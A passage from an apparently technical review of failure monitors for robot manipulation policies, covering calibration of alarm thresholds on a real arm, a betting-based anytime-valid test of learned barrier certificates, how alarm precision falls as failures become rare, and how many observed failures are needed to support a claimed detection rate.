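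On the real arm, every version scored below the monitor that always predicts failure. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because about 60% of the test rollouts failed and frequent alarms raise F1 when failures are common. Still, a score of 0.24 means that the detector missed most of π0's failures. Rajaprakash and colleagues base their main comparison on averages over target false-alarm rates from 10% to 90%, most of which few operators would accept. On these averages, the full method beats the original in all four cases. They also report gains in ROC-AUC, but they calculate it from the same range of targets, so the values can't be compared with the AUROC figures in other papers.

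The method required 62 extra rollouts on the real arm for π0 and 63 for π0-FAST, on top of about 85 for each. Even so, the original calibration set for π0 contained only 14 successes, too few for a 5% bound by the rank argument. Training in simulation and calibrating on the real arm worked better than using only the smaller set of real rollouts, so it may reduce the number of real rollouts needed.

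Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore exchangeability and may fail under changes they didn't include. Even if the altered scenes match the robot's future work, the bound limits only their average false-alarm rate, so one type of change could cause most of the false alarms.

### A test that needs no calibration rollouts

A barrier certificate is a function *B* of the robot's state that bounds the probability of leaving a safe region. *B* must never be negative, must be at least 1 outside the region, and must not rise on average from one step to the next. If all three conditions hold and *B* starts at 0.02, the robot has at most a 2% chance of leaving the region. When a neural network learns *B* from data, the third condition may fail in a new environment.

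Cao and colleagues test this condition while the robot works by means of an imaginary bet. The bettor starts with a capital *M* of 1 and gains when *B* rises:

*M*ₜ₊₁ = *M*ₜ × [1 + λₜ × (*B*ₜ₊₁ − *B*ₜ)]

The stake λ can depend only on what has happened so far, and a cap on the stake stops the capital from becoming negative. With a stake of 5, a rise in *B* from 0.10 to 0.14 turns a capital of 1 into 1.2, and a fall to 0.06 turns it into 0.8. The monitor bets more when *B* has recently been rising.

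If *B* doesn't rise on average, the capital can't grow on average either, whatever the stakes. Suppose the capital reaches 20 with probability *p*, and the bettor stops there. The average capital is then at least 20*p*, but it can't exceed 1, so *p* is at most 5%. An alarm that sounds when the capital reaches 20 therefore has a false-alarm probability of at most 5% per episode. This bound holds no matter when the episode stops, so statisticians call the test anytime-valid. The bound doesn't require the new task to resemble an old one.

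In a simulated test with π0.5, Cao and colleagues introduced faults such as rotated commands or a constant push on the hand, and counted a rollout as unsafe if the robot left a box-shaped workspace. Of 180 faulty rollouts, 83 left the box when the robot did not respond to alarms, compared with 19 when an alarm stopped the arm. No rollout without a fault raised an alarm. The barrier calculation and test took 0.43 milliseconds per step.

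These results used a setting that lowers the threshold early in the rollout, which raises the proven bound on false alarms from the nominal 10% to about 27%. With the standard threshold, which guarantees 10%, 40 of the 180 rollouts left the box. In some cases, the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before the test had enough evidence. Stopping also didn't help the robot complete the task, which it did in 10 of the faulty rollouts with the stop and 12 without it.

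The main drawback is that the monitor needs a barrier function for the robot and its safe region. An alarm means that this function no longer fits the robot's behaviour, but the robot may still stay in the region and complete its task. The 5% false-alarm limit applies to each episode separately. To keep the probability of any false alarm in 100 episodes below 5%, the threshold would have to rise from 20 to 2,000, which would delay alarms.

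The same kind of bet can test whether an old failure threshold still works on a new task. Each successful rollout multiplies the capital by 5.75 if it triggered an alarm and by 0.75 if it didn't. These factors average 1 when the false-alarm rate is 5%. In the example where every score shifted upwards, the first two successes would raise the capital to 33, enough to reject the old threshold. The team can check after every rollout without raising the risk of a wrong rejection above 5%, but it has to let rollouts continue after an alarm to see whether they succeed.

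### What an operator sees

Suppose a monitor catches 80% of failures and interrupts 5% of successes, and both rates hold on the new task. The table shows what happens in 1,000 runs.

| Runs that fail | Genuine alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16 | 49 | 25% | 4 |
| 5% | 40 | 48 | 46% | 10 |
| 10% | 80 | 45 | 64% | 20 |
| 30% | 240 | 35 | 87% | 60 |

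The monitor is the same in every row. An operator who starts with a robot that fails 30% of the time will learn to trust the alarms. As the policy improves, most alarms become false, and the operator may start to ignore them just when the remaining failures are rare and unexpected.

When failures are rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of genuine alarms more than catching additional failures does. At a failure rate of 2%, catching every failure would raise that share from 25% to only 29%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 40%. At the 45.5% false-alarm rate of the tenth task in the earlier example, only about one alarm in 29 would be genuine.

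### Fifty-nine failures

To claim a detection rate, a team has to test the monitor on failures. A monitor that catches 95% of failures has a 5.1% chance of catching 58 independent failures in a row (0.95⁵⁸) and a 4.8% chance of catching 59. A monitor with a lower detection rate has an even smaller chance, so catching all 59 supports a claim of at least 95% detection with 95% confidence. If the monitor misses one failure, the team needs 93 failures in total to support the same claim, and if it misses two, 124.

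| Detection rate claimed | Failures needed, with no misses | Attempts if 30% fail | Attempts if 2% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 47 | 700 |
| 90% | 29 | 97 | 1,450 |
| 95% | 59 | 197 | 2,950 |
| 99% | 299 | 997 | 14,950 |

Many published tests on real robots are much smaller. Sentinel caught all ten failures in its chair test, so we can be 95% confident that its detection rate there is at least 74%.

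The failures also have to come from the task named in the claim, because catching dropped mugs doesn't show that a detector catches spills. If 59 failures come from ten tasks, each task contributes about six on average. Catching all six supports a detection rate of only 61% for that task, and a task that contributed none could have a detection rate of zero.

The mix of failures within the task matters for the same reason. A team can produce 59 failures quickly by pushing the robot or hiding the mug, but these may be easier to detect than a grasp that slips by itself. Fifty-nine failures from one afternoon with a loose gripper are not independent, so they provide less evidence than the calculation assumes. A safety-case claim that the robot stops in most failures therefore needs evidence from failures during normal attempts at the task, preferably over many days. If the team changes the policy,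 the detector or the threshold, it has to start counting again.
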